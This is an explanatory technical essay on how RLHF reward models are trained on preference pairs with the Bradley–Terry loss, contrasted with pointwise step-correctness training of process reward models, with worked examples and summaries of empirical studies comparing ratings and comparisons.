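# Why RLHF reward models are trained on preference pairs, and how this differs from training on step-by-step correctness labels

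## What is a reward model, and which two training objectives are being compared?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a text written by a language model and returns a score for how good the text is. Developers use this score in two ways. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm adjusts the language model so that its outputs earn higher scores. In best-of-N sampling, the language model stays unchanged but writes N answers to the same prompt, and the user receives the answer with the highest score.

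There are two standard ways to train a reward model. Developers of chat assistants mostly collect pairs of responses, ask a person which is better, and train the network to give that response the higher score. Researchers who work on mathematical reasoning mostly split a solution into steps, label each step correct or incorrect, and train the network to predict the labels. The two methods use different loss functions (a loss function is the quantity that training reduces), so their scores mean different things.

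### The RLHF pipeline

The preference pairs come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2026) writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the method began with problems whose goals are hard to specify and became famous with the release of ChatGPT. Developers start with a pretrained language model, collect human judgements, train a reward model on them, and then optimise the language model against the reward model's output.

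*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail an early example of RLHF, OpenAI's InstructGPT, which was built on the pretrained model GPT-3. About 40 contracted labellers wrote example answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. The labellers also ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters on these rankings to predict which response a labeller would prefer. It then used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to adjust the fine-tuned model, called the policy, so that its responses scored higher on the reward model, with a penalty for drifting from its starting point. Labellers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion.

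RLHF is now one of several training methods used after pretraining. Lambert lists it alongside instruction fine-tuning and a newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which works on tasks whose answers a program can check. That check can often replace a reward model's learned score, but developers still need a reward model for tasks that a program can't check.

### Scores and probabilities

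*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) defines the RLHF reward model as a network that maps an input and an output to a scalar score, meaning a single number.

The reward model is nearly always a language model with a different final layer. An ordinary language model's final layer turns its internal state into one number for every item in its vocabulary, and the probabilities of the next token are calculated from those numbers. Ouyang and colleagues removed this layer and trained the network to output a single number instead. In the usual version, which Lambert describes in the book's chapter on reward modelling, a small linear layer computes the score from the internal state at the last token of the response, when the network has processed both the prompt and the full response. The score can be any real number. A score of 3.2 has no obvious meaning on its own, and much of the difference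 between the two training objectives is whether they give it one.

To get from a score to a probability, both recipes use the sigmoid function:

σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

It squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Zero becomes 0.5, 2 becomes about 0.88, and −2 becomes about 0.12.

The other ingredient is cross-entropy, which measures how badly a predicted probability p fits a label y that is either 1 or 0:

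−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Only one of the two terms contributes to the loss for any given label. If p is 0.9, the loss is −log 0.9, about 0.11, when the label is 1, and −log 0.1, about 2.30, when the label is 0. The loss for a wrong prediction grows without limit as the prediction becomes more confident.

### Two tasks, one to rank and one to mark

Suppose a five-year-old asks why the sky is blue, and a language model writes two explanations. One is that sunlight is all the colours mixed together, and the air scatters the blue part most, so blue light reaches your eyes from the whole sky. The other is that molecules in the atmosphere scatter short wavelengths more strongly than long ones. Both are true, so marking them right or wrong would not separate them. Most parents would still rank the first higher for a child that age, even if they couldn't say what score either deserves.

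A math problem might ask what 12 pens cost at three for $2. A good solution first works out that 12/3 = 4, so there are four lots of three pens, and then that 4 × 2 = 8, so they cost $8. A faulty solution has the same first step but then writes 4 × 2 = 6. Anyone who can do this arithmetic can mark each step as right or wrong without seeing another solution. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems of this kind, which take between two and eight steps to solve.

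### The two losses

The explanations of the sky make a preference pair: two responses to one prompt, plus a label for which one a person preferred. Write r_w for the score of the preferred response (w for winner) and r_l for the score of the other. The loss on the pair is

−log σ(r_w − r_l)

The difference r_w − r_l is the margin. Suppose the child-friendly explanation scores 1.5 and the technical one 0.5. The margin is 1, σ(1) is about 0.73, and the loss is about 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the margin would be −1 and the loss about 1.31. Training therefore raises the preferred response's score relative to the other's. The formula follows from the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption that the probability of preferring A to B is the sigmoid of the difference of their scores. To train on rankings with this loss, Ouyang and colleagues split each ranking into all its pairs, six for four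 responses and 36 for nine, and averaged the loss over them.

The pens problem comes with a step label for every line, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. The network outputs a score for each step, given the prompt and the steps before it (together, the prefix), and the sigmoid turns that score into a probability p that the step is correct. The loss on the solution is the sum over its steps of

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

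*SPARE* (2025), a paper on labelling reasoning steps automatically, writes the loss in this form, with a scalar score inside a sigmoid at each step. If the network gives the two lines of the good solution probabilities of 0.95 and 0.90, the loss is 0.05 + 0.11 = 0.16. If it gives the faulty solution 0.95 for the first line, which is correct, and 0.80 for the incorrect line 4 × 2 = 6, the loss is 0.05 + 1.61 = 1.66, and nearly all of it comes from the incorrect line. Training lowers that line's score whether or not the data include a correct solution to compare it with.

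People use "cross-entropy" for both losses. Ouyang and colleagues use it for the loss on pairs, with the comparisons as the labels, and this is correct because the formula is the cross-entropy of the prediction that the first response will be preferred. The pairwise loss applies the sigmoid to the difference between two scores to get the probability that one response is preferred to the other, while the step-level loss applies it to a single score to get the probability that a step is correct. Better names for them are contrastive loss and pointwise loss. Lambert defines a loss as contrastive if its value comes from comparing two or more examples, whereas other losses treat each example independently.

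The contrast between the two objectives also doesn't depend on cross-entropy, because squared error, the squared difference between prediction and label, likewise compares one prediction with one label. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists it as another pointwise option. Cobbe and colleagues used squared error for their models and found that switching to cross-entropy made a negligible difference.

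### Two choices, four models

The chat recipe uses preference pairs, which give relative labels to whole responses, while the mathematics recipe uses step marks, which give absolute labels to single lines. The type of label and the amount of text it covers can be chosen separately, so there are four possible kinds of reward model.

| | Relative label: this one is better than that one | Absolute label: this one is correct or incorrect |
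|---|---|---|
| **Whole response** | Bradley–Terry reward model. Contrastive loss on two responses to the same prompt. | Outcome reward model. Pointwise loss on whether a solution reaches the right answer. |
| **Single step** | Step-comparison model. Contrastive loss on two candidate next steps after the same prefix. | Process reward model. Pointwise loss on each step's own label, summed over the solution. |

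The InstructGPT reward model belongs at the top left, and so do most reward models in RLHF.

The outcome reward model began with Cobbe and colleagues, who called theirs a verifier. The current name comes from *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022). Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each solution only by its final answer, and trained a network to output the probability that a solution is correct. Because each sample has its own label, training doesn't require a second response to the same prompt.

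A model's row depends on the unit its label describes, regardless of how many numbers the model outputs. This model is easy to misplace because it often outputs more than one number per solution. The verifier of Cobbe and colleagues made a prediction after every token by default, and the outcome model of Uesato and colleagues made one after every step. But all the predictions within a solution have the same target, which depends only on the final answer. In the faulty pens solution, the correct line 12/3 = 4 gets the target "incorrect" because the final answer was 6. Conversely, a solution that wrote 12 − 4 = 8 would reach the right answer through invalid reasoning, and every part of it would count as correct.

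A process reward model gets a separate target for each step. The standard reference is *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), for which labellers marked steps as positive, negative or neutral. The model makes its prediction after the last token of each step. Instead of adding a scalar output, Lightman and colleagues trained the model to predict the label as a single token, which changes the output format but keeps the objective pointwise. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions.

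"Correct" is more ambiguous for steps than for answers. Uesato and colleagues label each step by whether all the steps so far are correct, so a flawless line that follows a mistake still counts as incorrect. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that some papers instead use the term "process reward model" for a network that estimates the chance that a partial solution will eventually reach the right answer. That chance can be decent even when the latest step is wrong, because a capable policy that has just written 4 × 2 = 6 might notice the mistake on the next line and recover. For comparing the losses, the relevant meaning is the narrower one, a model trained on correctness labels for steps.

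The bottom left cell of the table, the least familiar of the four, is the contrastive loss for steps. Zheng and colleagues present it alongside the pointwise loss as another way to train the same kind of network. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) base their method in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* on it, though they note that process reward models typically use pointwise cross-entropy. Each of their pairs consists of a correct and an incorrect next step after the same prefix. In the pens example, the prefix would be the problem and the line 12/3 = 4, and the network would have to score 4 × 2 = 8 above 4 × 2 = 6. The loss is again −log σ of the margin, now between the scores of two steps instead of two responses.

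Preference pairs can also be built from an answer key, which makes the resulting model seem to fit two columns. For example, of the two complete pens solutions, the one that ends in 8 can be labeled "chosen" and the one that ends in 6 "rejected". Lambert blames this practice for much of the confusion over the term outcome reward model. He says the result is still a Bradley–Terry model, because the loss is contrastive and applies to whole sequences. That seems right, because once the solutions are paired, the loss contains only the fact that one beats the other. The absolute labels from the answer key, which mark one solution as correct and the other as incorrect, never reach the network.

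### Why the usual contrast misleads

Comparing "RLHF reward models" with "process reward models" means comparing the top left of the table with the bottom right. These differ in both the kind of label and the unit, so any difference in behaviour could come from either. For example, if a process reward model detects an arithmetic slip that a chat reward model misses, we can't tell from this comparison whether the improvement came from using absolute labels or from looking at one line at a time.

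The best-known experiments on process supervision also don't settle whether absolute labels work better than preferences, because they used only absolute labels (the right-hand column) and compared labeling final answers with labeling steps. Uesato and colleagues used an outcome model and a process model to choose among 96 sampled solutions per problem on GSM8K, and the final answers were wrong 14.8% and 14.1% of the time, which is close to a tie. Lightman and colleagues worked on MATH, a much harder set of problems, and found a clear advantage for process supervision, including in smaller-scale runs where the models trained on identical solutions and only the supervision differed. They attributed the difference from the earlier result to the amount of process supervision.

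An experiment that isolates the effect of the contrastive loss has to change only the objective and keep the unit, whether a step or a whole response, the same. Agrawal and colleagues did this for steps by training two identical networks on the same matched data, with one learning absolute labels and the other learning preferences. Doing the same for whole responses requires tasks where a complete answer is right or wrong, as in the pens example. The explanations of the sky wouldn't work because they have no absolute label to train on.

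## Why ask which response is better instead of how good each one is?

Developers don't have to collect comparisons just because there is no answer key for which explanation of the blue sky is better. They could show people one explanation at a time, ask for a rating from 1 to 7, and train a reward model to predict the rating with squared error. The loss would then be pointwise, as it is for a process reward model. Developers who collect comparisons assume that people compare responses more reliably than they score them.

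### What can go wrong with a score

A rating depends on the rater as well as on the response. Suppose a generous rater would give the child-friendly explanation a 7 and the technical one a 6, while a strict rater would give them a 5 and a 4. Both prefer the child-friendly one. But if the strict rater scores only the child-friendly explanation and the generous rater scores only the technical one, the technical one will have the higher score in the dataset, 6 to 5. If each rater compares the two explanations instead, both will choose the child-friendly one despite their difference in strictness.

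One person's standards can also drift over an afternoon, and they may change from prompt to prompt, since a 5 for a limerick hardly means the same thing as a 5 for tax advice. When two responses answer the same prompt, the prompt shifts the rater's scale equally for both, and the pairwise loss cancels that shift by subtracting one score from the other.

For some tasks, people can't say what a score should measure. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to teach simulated robots behaviours such as a backflip, which a person can recognise but would struggle to define as a formula. They showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. Each answer took three to five seconds on average, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach the new behaviours. They found that in some domains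 people could compare clips more easily than give absolute scores, and that the comparisons were just as useful for learning what people wanted.

### How noisy are scores and comparisons?

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, measured the difference between scoring and comparing on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid jobs. They recruited 100 people for each of seven tasks and randomly gave each person either the scoring or the comparison version. In one task, people either estimated the distance between two American cities or picked which of two pairs of cities was farther apart.

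To compare the two kinds of answer, the researchers turned the scores into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was larger, and they counted a tie as half an error. Five tasks had true answers. The other two, rating advertising taglines and rating the relevance of search results, had none, so there "error" means how often people's answers disagreed with each other. The same six researchers published a second set of figures a year later, in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015):

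| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Age from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distance between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
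| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparisons were less noisy in six of the seven tasks, and people finished the comparison version sooner in all seven, although the times are for whole tasks, not single answers. The 2014 figures favoured comparisons more strongly, with less noise in all seven tasks and an error of 46% instead of 20% for distance scores.

Shah and colleagues suggest that people don't compare two things by scoring each and subtracting. If they did, their comparisons would contain the errors of both scores, and would be wrong as often as comparisons calculated from separate scores.

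This evidence is weaker than it looks for chat responses. Most of the tasks involve estimating a physical quantity or a count. The task most like judging a chatbot's writing is rating taglines for originality, clarity and relevance, and on that task scoring did slightly better than comparison in the later figures.

### Why fewer errors may not be enough

A comparison also contains less information than a score. A score between 0 and 100 can take about a hundred values, while a comparison can take only two. Scores of 90 and 20 give the same comparison as scores of 51 and 50, since the first response is better in both cases.

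A researcher can derive comparisons from scores but can't recover the scores from the comparisons. Processing data can't add information about what the data measure, a result in information theory called the data processing inequality. So if people's direct comparisons were exactly as noisy as comparisons derived from their scores, an ideal statistician would never do worse with the scores and would usually do better.

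Suppose a rater perceives the quality gap between two responses with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. If the responses are equally good, one report of the perceived gap as a number gives as much information about the true gap as about 1.6 verdicts of "first" or "second". If the true gap is 2σ, the number gives as much information as about 7.6 verdicts, because nearly all the verdicts come out the same and reveal little about the size of the gap.

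Comparisons therefore have to be less noisy by some margin before they are the better choice. Shah and colleagues looked for that margin with a simple model. There are d items, each with a true quality, and n judgements spread evenly over them. A score is the item's quality plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ_s. A comparison is the sign of the difference between two qualities plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ_c. For each method they calculated the minimax risk, which is the expected squared error of the best possible estimator in the situation that is worst for it. When n is large, the risk per item is

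scores: σ_s² · d/n

comparisons: C · σ_c² · d/n, with C between 0.0008κ and 5/κ²

The first line is the rule for averages. With 20 items and 1,000 scores, each item gets 50, and averaging them divides the variance by 50. In the second line, κ depends on how far apart the items' qualities can be relative to the noise, and is always below 1/4.

Since d/n appears in both lines, it cancels, and comparisons are better if C · σ_c² is smaller than σ_s², however many responses there are to evaluate. The choice therefore depends on the noise and the range of qualities. The theorem locates the threshold only loosely. With κ below 1/4, the lower bound on C is under 0.0002 and the upper bound is over 80, so comparisons are guaranteed to be better only if their noise variance is more than 80 times smaller than that of scores. The theorem doesn't establish which is better when both are equally noisy, and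 the argument for scores in that case rests on the data processing inequality.

The researchers also pooled real answers from five people at a time for the three tasks that allowed it. Estimates from comparisons ordered the items better in all three. In squared error, which also measures whether the gaps between items are the right size, comparisons were clearly better only for distances (0.168 against 0.330). For spelling and piano notes, the difference between the two methods was within the margin of error. I would put little weight on the distance result, because the pooled distance scores had almost no rank correlation with the truth (0.085). That fits the 46% error published in 2014 much better than the 20% published in 2015.

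The 2014 paper's practical advice is to collect a few answers of each kind where the truth is known, measure the noise, and then choose a kind. This works for city distances, but explanations of the sky have no known truth to measure against, so developers have to train models on both kinds of data and see which model is better.

### Comparisons against perfect scores

Christiano and colleagues ran one such test without human raters. They used simulated robot tasks and Atari games, which have a built-in reward that the learning system normally sees, and hid that reward from the system. This let them fit one reward model to comparisons derived from the built-in reward and another to the reward values themselves, as if a rater had given flawless scores.

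On the robot control tasks, the model trained on comparisons worked much better than the one trained on flawless scores, even though the data processing inequality implies that the scores contain at least as much information. Christiano and colleagues think this is probably because the size of the rewards varies a lot in these tasks, which makes predicting them a hard regression problem. With squared error, a prediction that is 10% off on a clip worth 1,000 adds 10,000 to the loss, while one that is 10% off on a clip worth 1 adds 0.01, so training concentrates on the few clips with huge rewards. A model that only has to predict which clip is better avoids this problem.

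In the Atari games they had clipped the rewards, so there were no huge values to distort training, and neither method was consistently better.

The inequality still holds because it describes the best possible use of the data, which a neural network trained with squared error doesn't achieve. But the test shows that comparisons can make training easier for reasons unrelated to human error. It is less clear how much this applies to chat responses, because a 1-to-7 rating scale has a fixed range, as the clipped Atari rewards did.

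### Ratings and preferences on the same responses

For language models, a dataset from NVIDIA comes closest to a fair comparison of ratings and preferences. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) point out in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that earlier comparisons used different prompts and responses for each approach, so nobody could tell whether the labels or the texts made the difference. They collected both kinds of label on the same texts.

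Annotators saw a prompt with two responses and rated each response on five-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. Then they chose the better response and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. They could not call a tie. Three to five people judged most pairs. The researchers averaged the three most similar judgements and discarded pairs on which people disagreed too much or had no clear preference on average, which left 7,118 pairs.

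The strength of annotators' preferences correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. But a five-point scale is too coarse to capture some differences. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time.

Wang and colleagues then trained reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model scores the better response higher in each of 2,985 pairs.

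| Training | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings, squared error | 93.0 |
| Preferences, standard pairwise loss | 91.5 |
| Preferences, pairwise loss weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then preferences weighted by strength | 93.7 |

The standard pairwise loss did worst. It treats "slightly better" and "much better" alike, so it discards part of what the annotators reported. The weighted version multiplies a pair's loss by 1, 2 or 3 depending on how strong the preference is, and it did almost as well as training on the ratings. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the labels matters little as long as the loss uses all the information in them.

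That conclusion seems right to me, but the differences are small. With 2,985 test pairs, an accuracy near 93% has a standard error of about half a percentage point, and the researchers picked the checkpoint of each model that scored highest on RewardBench out of several. The 0.3-point gap between ratings and weighted preferences is meaningless. The ranking of the other rows is more plausible, but it could also change if the experiment were repeated.

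Although ratings and preferences are similar, Wang and colleagues got poor results when they replaced real preferences with pairs made from ratings, calling the higher-rated response the winner. When they further trained a model that had already been trained on the ratings, the converted pairs left its accuracy at 92.9, while real preferences raised it to 93.7. The converted pairs contained nothing new, since the model had already learned from those same ratings.

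In a second test, the researchers used each set of pairs for direct preference optimisation, a method that trains the policy on pairs without a separate reward model. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark where a GPT-4 model compares answers with those of a reference model, training on real preferences raised the original Llama's score from 38.1 to 40.4, while training on converted ratings lowered it to 32.6. On Arena Hard, a similar benchmark with harder prompts, both lowered the original's score of 55.7, real preferences to 52.8 and converted ratings to 47.7.

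Wang and colleagues hypothesize that people who rate responses individually have different expectations from people who rank them, so subtracting two ratings doesn't reproduce the comparison. Two responses can both deserve a 3 for helpfulness even though one is preferable, and subtracting their ratings doesn't show which. The 45.5% figure supports this.

### When ratings and comparisons disagree

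In the NVIDIA dataset, the same annotators rated and compared two responses that they saw together, which probably made their answers more consistent. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected ratings and comparisons independently, and the results were far less consistent. The researchers had Alpaca-7B, a small language model, write five responses to each of about 5,200 instructions. People and GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, then rated single responses from 1 to 7 and compared pairs, with "equal" as an option.

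When the researchers converted the ratings into comparisons, the results disagreed with the direct comparisons in 59.4% of the human cases and 58% of GPT-3.5's. These figures overstate the conflict, because in most of the disagreements one method produced a tie and the other a winner. The higher-rated response lost the direct comparison in 14.2% of the human cases and 8.9% of GPT-3.5's. But when both methods produced a winner, the winners differed about a third of the time (34% for people and 38% for GPT-3.5).

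Part of this disagreement is ordinary noise. Bansal and colleagues also checked how often one person's comparison matched the majority of three others, counting half a match if only one side called a tie, and got 62.7%. By the same rule, human ratings and comparisons of the same responses match about 63% of the time, so they disagree roughly as much as two sets of people making the same comparison.

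But noise doesn't explain all the disagreement between comparisons and ratings, because people seem to pay attention to different qualities in each task. In one example, the people who compared two responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while the people who rated them marked the dense one down for its density and for not following the instructions.

This affects how we should interpret tests of reward models. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca responses, and had people judge the picks against responses from an older OpenAI model. When the judges made comparisons, the reward model trained on comparisons improved Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on ratings improved it by 5.3. When the judges gave ratings, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points.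 Each reward model did better when the judges gave the kind of feedback it was trained on, though the one trained on ratings led by only 0.7 points.

Which labels are better may depend on how the reward models are tested. RewardBench, for instance, tests only whether a model scores the better of two responses higher, which should favour models trained on comparisons. That makes the strong result for ratings in the NVIDIA experiment more impressive.

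### When the rater is a language model

The original case for comparisons was based on the weaknesses of human raters. Models used as raters have somewhat different weaknesses, most obviously sensitivity to the order of the responses. Wang and colleagues' annotators chose the second response slightly more often than the first (41.6% of the time against 36.5%). Wang and colleagues also cite a 2023 study that reported a position bias of between 25% and 75% for GPT-4 and Claude as judges. A judge that grades one response at a time can't have this bias.

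To control for the order in which the responses appeared, Bansal and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 about every pair twice, once in each order, and recorded a tie if the verdict flipped. This doubles the number of queries, and there are already more pairs than responses, since five responses need five ratings but make ten pairs. They paid $600 for 46,500 comparisons and $150 for 24,600 ratings.

GPT-3.5 rated most responses a 5 or a 6, so 57% of the pairs tied, compared with 47% when it compared the responses directly. Ratings aren't affected by the order in which responses are shown, but they are of little use for training if nearly all of them are the same. These results are for models from 2023, and newer judges may well be less sensitive to order and use more of the scale.

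The order problem doesn't carry over directly to the reward models used in RLHF. They learn from comparisons, but once trained they score one response at a time, so they have no first or second position to favour. Wang and colleagues also trained judges that read both responses together. Those that wrote a justification before the verdict reached at most 88.1 on RewardBench, and one that gave only the verdict reached 90.0. The reward model, which scored each response separately and was trained on the same preferences with the weighted pairwise loss, reached 92.7.

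## How does a preference become the negative log-sigmoid of a reward difference?

A comparison records only which of two responses a rater preferred, but the reward model has to score every response. The pairwise loss, −log σ(r_w − r_l), connects scores to preferences through an assumption about how people choose. That assumption is decades older than language models, and parts of it are doubtful.

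### From a noisy judgement to a sigmoid

Call the child-friendly explanation of the sky A and the technical one B. Suppose each has a true quality, r_A and r_B, that nobody observes directly. A rater perceives each quality with some error, e_A or e_B, and picks the response that seems better. The rater therefore picks A when

r_A + e_A > r_B + e_B

How often this happens depends on the distribution of the errors. The Bradley–Terry model follows if the errors are independent and each has a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. The probability that a Gumbel error is below t is exp(−e^−t).

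Write m for r_A − r_B. If A's error happens to be t, the rater picks A as long as B's error is below t + m, which has probability exp(−e^−(t + m)). To get the overall probability, average this over all values of t, weighting each by the Gumbel density e^−t · exp(−e^−t):

P(A preferred to B) = ∫ e^−t · exp(−e^−t (1 + e^−m)) dt

Substituting u = e^−t turns this into the integral of exp(−u(1 + e^−m)) from zero to infinity, which is 1/(1 + e^−m). That is the sigmoid of m, so

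P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Put another way, the difference between two Gumbel errors has a logistic distribution, and the sigmoid is that distribution's cumulative curve.

Careful raters can also produce these errors. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, assume that each rater is perfectly consistent but has personal biases for or against each response, so the randomness comes from which rater gets the pair. They note that the same formula follows if the randomness is in the act of judging.

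Other error distributions give other curves. In 1927, the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed Gaussian errors, which replace the sigmoid with Φ, the cumulative curve of the normal distribution. When Φ is rescaled to fit the sigmoid as closely as possible, the two curves are hard to tell apart near the middle. At a margin of 1.5, the sigmoid gives 0.818 and the rescaled Φ gives 0.811.

The logistic and Gaussian losses differ more when a rater makes a choice to which the model assigned a very low probability. Suppose A scores 6 points above B and a rater picks B anyway. The loss is about 6.0 under the logistic assumption and about 8.5 under the Gaussian, and the gap widens as the margin grows, because the Gaussian loss rises with the square of the margin. A stray click would therefore distort a Gaussian reward model more. Sun and colleagues say the logistic version became the usual choice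 because it fitted data better and was mathematically convenient.

### The formula before RLHF

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry's 1952 model gives each item a positive strength p and sets the probability that A beats B to p_A/(p_A + p_B), so an item with strength 3 beats one with strength 1 with probability 3/4. Writing each strength as e^r and dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r_A) gives the sigmoid of r_A − r_B again.

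In 2005, Chris Burges and colleagues at Microsoft used the same probability in RankNet, a neural network that learned to order search results from pairs. Christiano and colleagues applied it to their clips of simulated robots in 2017. Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to language model outputs in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), where the reward model learned to predict the log odds that one summary is better than another. The loss used for InstructGPT's reward model came from that project.

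"Log odds" is the most direct reading of a margin. If p is the probability that a rater prefers A, the Bradley–Terry model sets

log(p/(1 − p)) = r_A − r_B

A margin of 0 means even odds, and a margin of 1.5 means odds of about 4.5 to 1.

### From the probability to the loss

The reward model is trained to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, a method called maximum likelihood. If the choices are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of σ(r_w − r_l) over all pairs. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and negating the sum turns maximization into minimization. Each pair then contributes −log σ(r_w − r_l) to the loss. This equals log(1 + e^(r_l − r_w)), the form some papers use.

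Lambert points out that the logarithm has to come before the averaging. Suppose 70% of raters prefer A and the model predicts that a rater will prefer A with probability p. The average probability the model assigns to the raters' choices is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1, so maximising it would make the model certain about a question on which people disagree. The average log probability is highest at p = 0.7.

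If the reward model scores the child-friendly explanation (A) 2.0 and the technical one (B) 0.5, the margin is 1.5 and the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is 0.818. The loss is −log 0.818 = 0.201 if the rater prefers A and −log 0.182 = 1.701 if the rater prefers B, a difference exactly equal to the margin.

This margin is realistic. If every pair had it, two raters would agree about 70% of the time (0.818² + 0.182²), close to the 72.6% agreement that Ouyang and colleagues found among their labellers.

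### Equal and opposite pushes

The gradient shows what a single comparison does to the scores. Differentiating the loss gives

for the preferred response: −(1 − σ(r_w − r_l))

for the other response: +(1 − σ(r_w − r_l))

Training moves each score against its gradient, which pushes the preferred response's score up and the other score down by the same amount. The size of the push, 1 − σ(margin), is the probability the model assigned to the choice the rater didn't make. In the sky example, this is 0.182 if the rater preferred A, which the model scored higher, and 0.818 if the rater preferred B.

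Like the loss, the push is contrastive. A response has no target score of its own, so the push on it depends on the score of the response it is paired with. If B had scored 1.9 instead of 0.5, the push on A would have been 0.475 instead of 0.182, even with A's score unchanged.

If many raters judge the same pair, the gradients from those who prefer A and those who prefer B cancel when the predicted probability for A equals the share of raters who prefer A. If 70% prefer A, that happens at a reward difference of log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85.

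Other losses on the margin have different resting points. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), pushes with constant force until the margin reaches 1 and then stops. The squared loss, (1 − margin)², pulls every margin towards 1 from either side. The table gives the margin that minimises each loss for different majorities:

| Loss on the margin | 60% prefer A | 90% prefer A | Everyone prefers A |
|---|---|---|---|
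| Negative log-sigmoid | 0.41 | 2.20 | no limit |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | anything from 1 up |
| Squared | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |

The hinge loss recovers which response the majority prefers but not the size of the majority. The squared loss recovers the size too, but confines the margin to between −1 and 1. Only the negative log-sigmoid gives a margin that can be read as log odds, which comes with the drawback shown in the last column.

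In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tried several other losses on the reward difference, including hinge and squared losses, and report that the plain Bradley–Terry loss did consistently better.

### Why similar responses get weaker updates

The gradient above is with respect to the scores, but training changes the network's parameters. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) showed in *When Distance Distracts* that the parameter update also grows with the distance between the network's representations of the two responses.

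This is easiest to see in the final linear layer, which computes the score as a weighted sum w·h of the numbers in the internal state h, plus a constant. The margin is then w·(h_w − h_l), and the gradient for the weights has size

(1 − σ(margin)) × (distance between h_w and h_l)

The two solutions to the pens problem differ only in their last number, so their representations may be very close. If they are, the weights hardly move even when the model ranks the solutions the wrong way round. The margin changes even less, because its change is the change in the weights multiplied by the same small difference between the representations. If the distance between the representations is a tenth as large, the margin moves by a hundredth as much. The representations of a polite refusal and a harmful answer are far apart by comparison, so that pair produces a large update.

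Xie and colleagues checked this on RewardBench by grouping pairs on which a model was equally wrong. Within each group, the gradient still grew with the distance. Reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and gradients.

Their remedy, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by the average distance in recent batches divided by the pair's own distance. They trained two small models, of about 2 and 3 billion parameters, on two datasets of 80,000 pairs each. Accuracy on reasoning pairs rose by 3 to 8 percentage points in all four cases, but in one of them accuracy on chat pairs fell from 86.0% to 83.8%. The results fit their explanation well, though we can't tell from models this small whether the problem persists in larger ones, which may already separate similar responses better.

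### What the two responses share cancels out

Suppose the reward model adds 100 to the score of every answer about the sky. The scores become 102.0 and 100.5, the margin is still 1.5, and the loss doesn't change. In general, if the score is a quality q(x, y) plus an offset c(x) that depends only on the prompt x, the margin between two responses to that prompt is

[q(x, y_w) + c(x)] − [q(x, y_l) + c(x)] = q(x, y_w) − q(x, y_l)

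The offset disappears, so the comparisons contain no information about it.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences. Ordinary logistic regression predicts a yes-or-no outcome by passing through a sigmoid the weighted sum of some features plus a constant. Here the features are the differences between two responses, and the constant drops out.

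Epidemiologists use the same trick in matched studies. To find out whether some exposure causes an illness, they can pair each patient with a healthy person of the same age from the same neighbourhood. Say the log odds of illness are a + c for the first person and b + c for the second, where a and b depend on exposure and c on everything they share. Given that exactly one of the two is ill, the probability that it's the first is

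e^(a + c)/(e^(a + c) + e^(b + c)) = σ(a − b)

This method, conditional logistic regression, removes the effect of age and neighbourhood without measuring it. For the same reason, a study that matches people on age can't be used to estimate the effect of age.

The formula also connects the pairwise and pointwise objectives. A pointwise model would treat each explanation of the sky as independently "good" or "bad", with log odds equal to its score. If we learn only that exactly one of them is good, the probability that it's A is σ(r_A − r_B). So the pairwise loss is the loss we get from a pointwise model when the label only identifies which response won.

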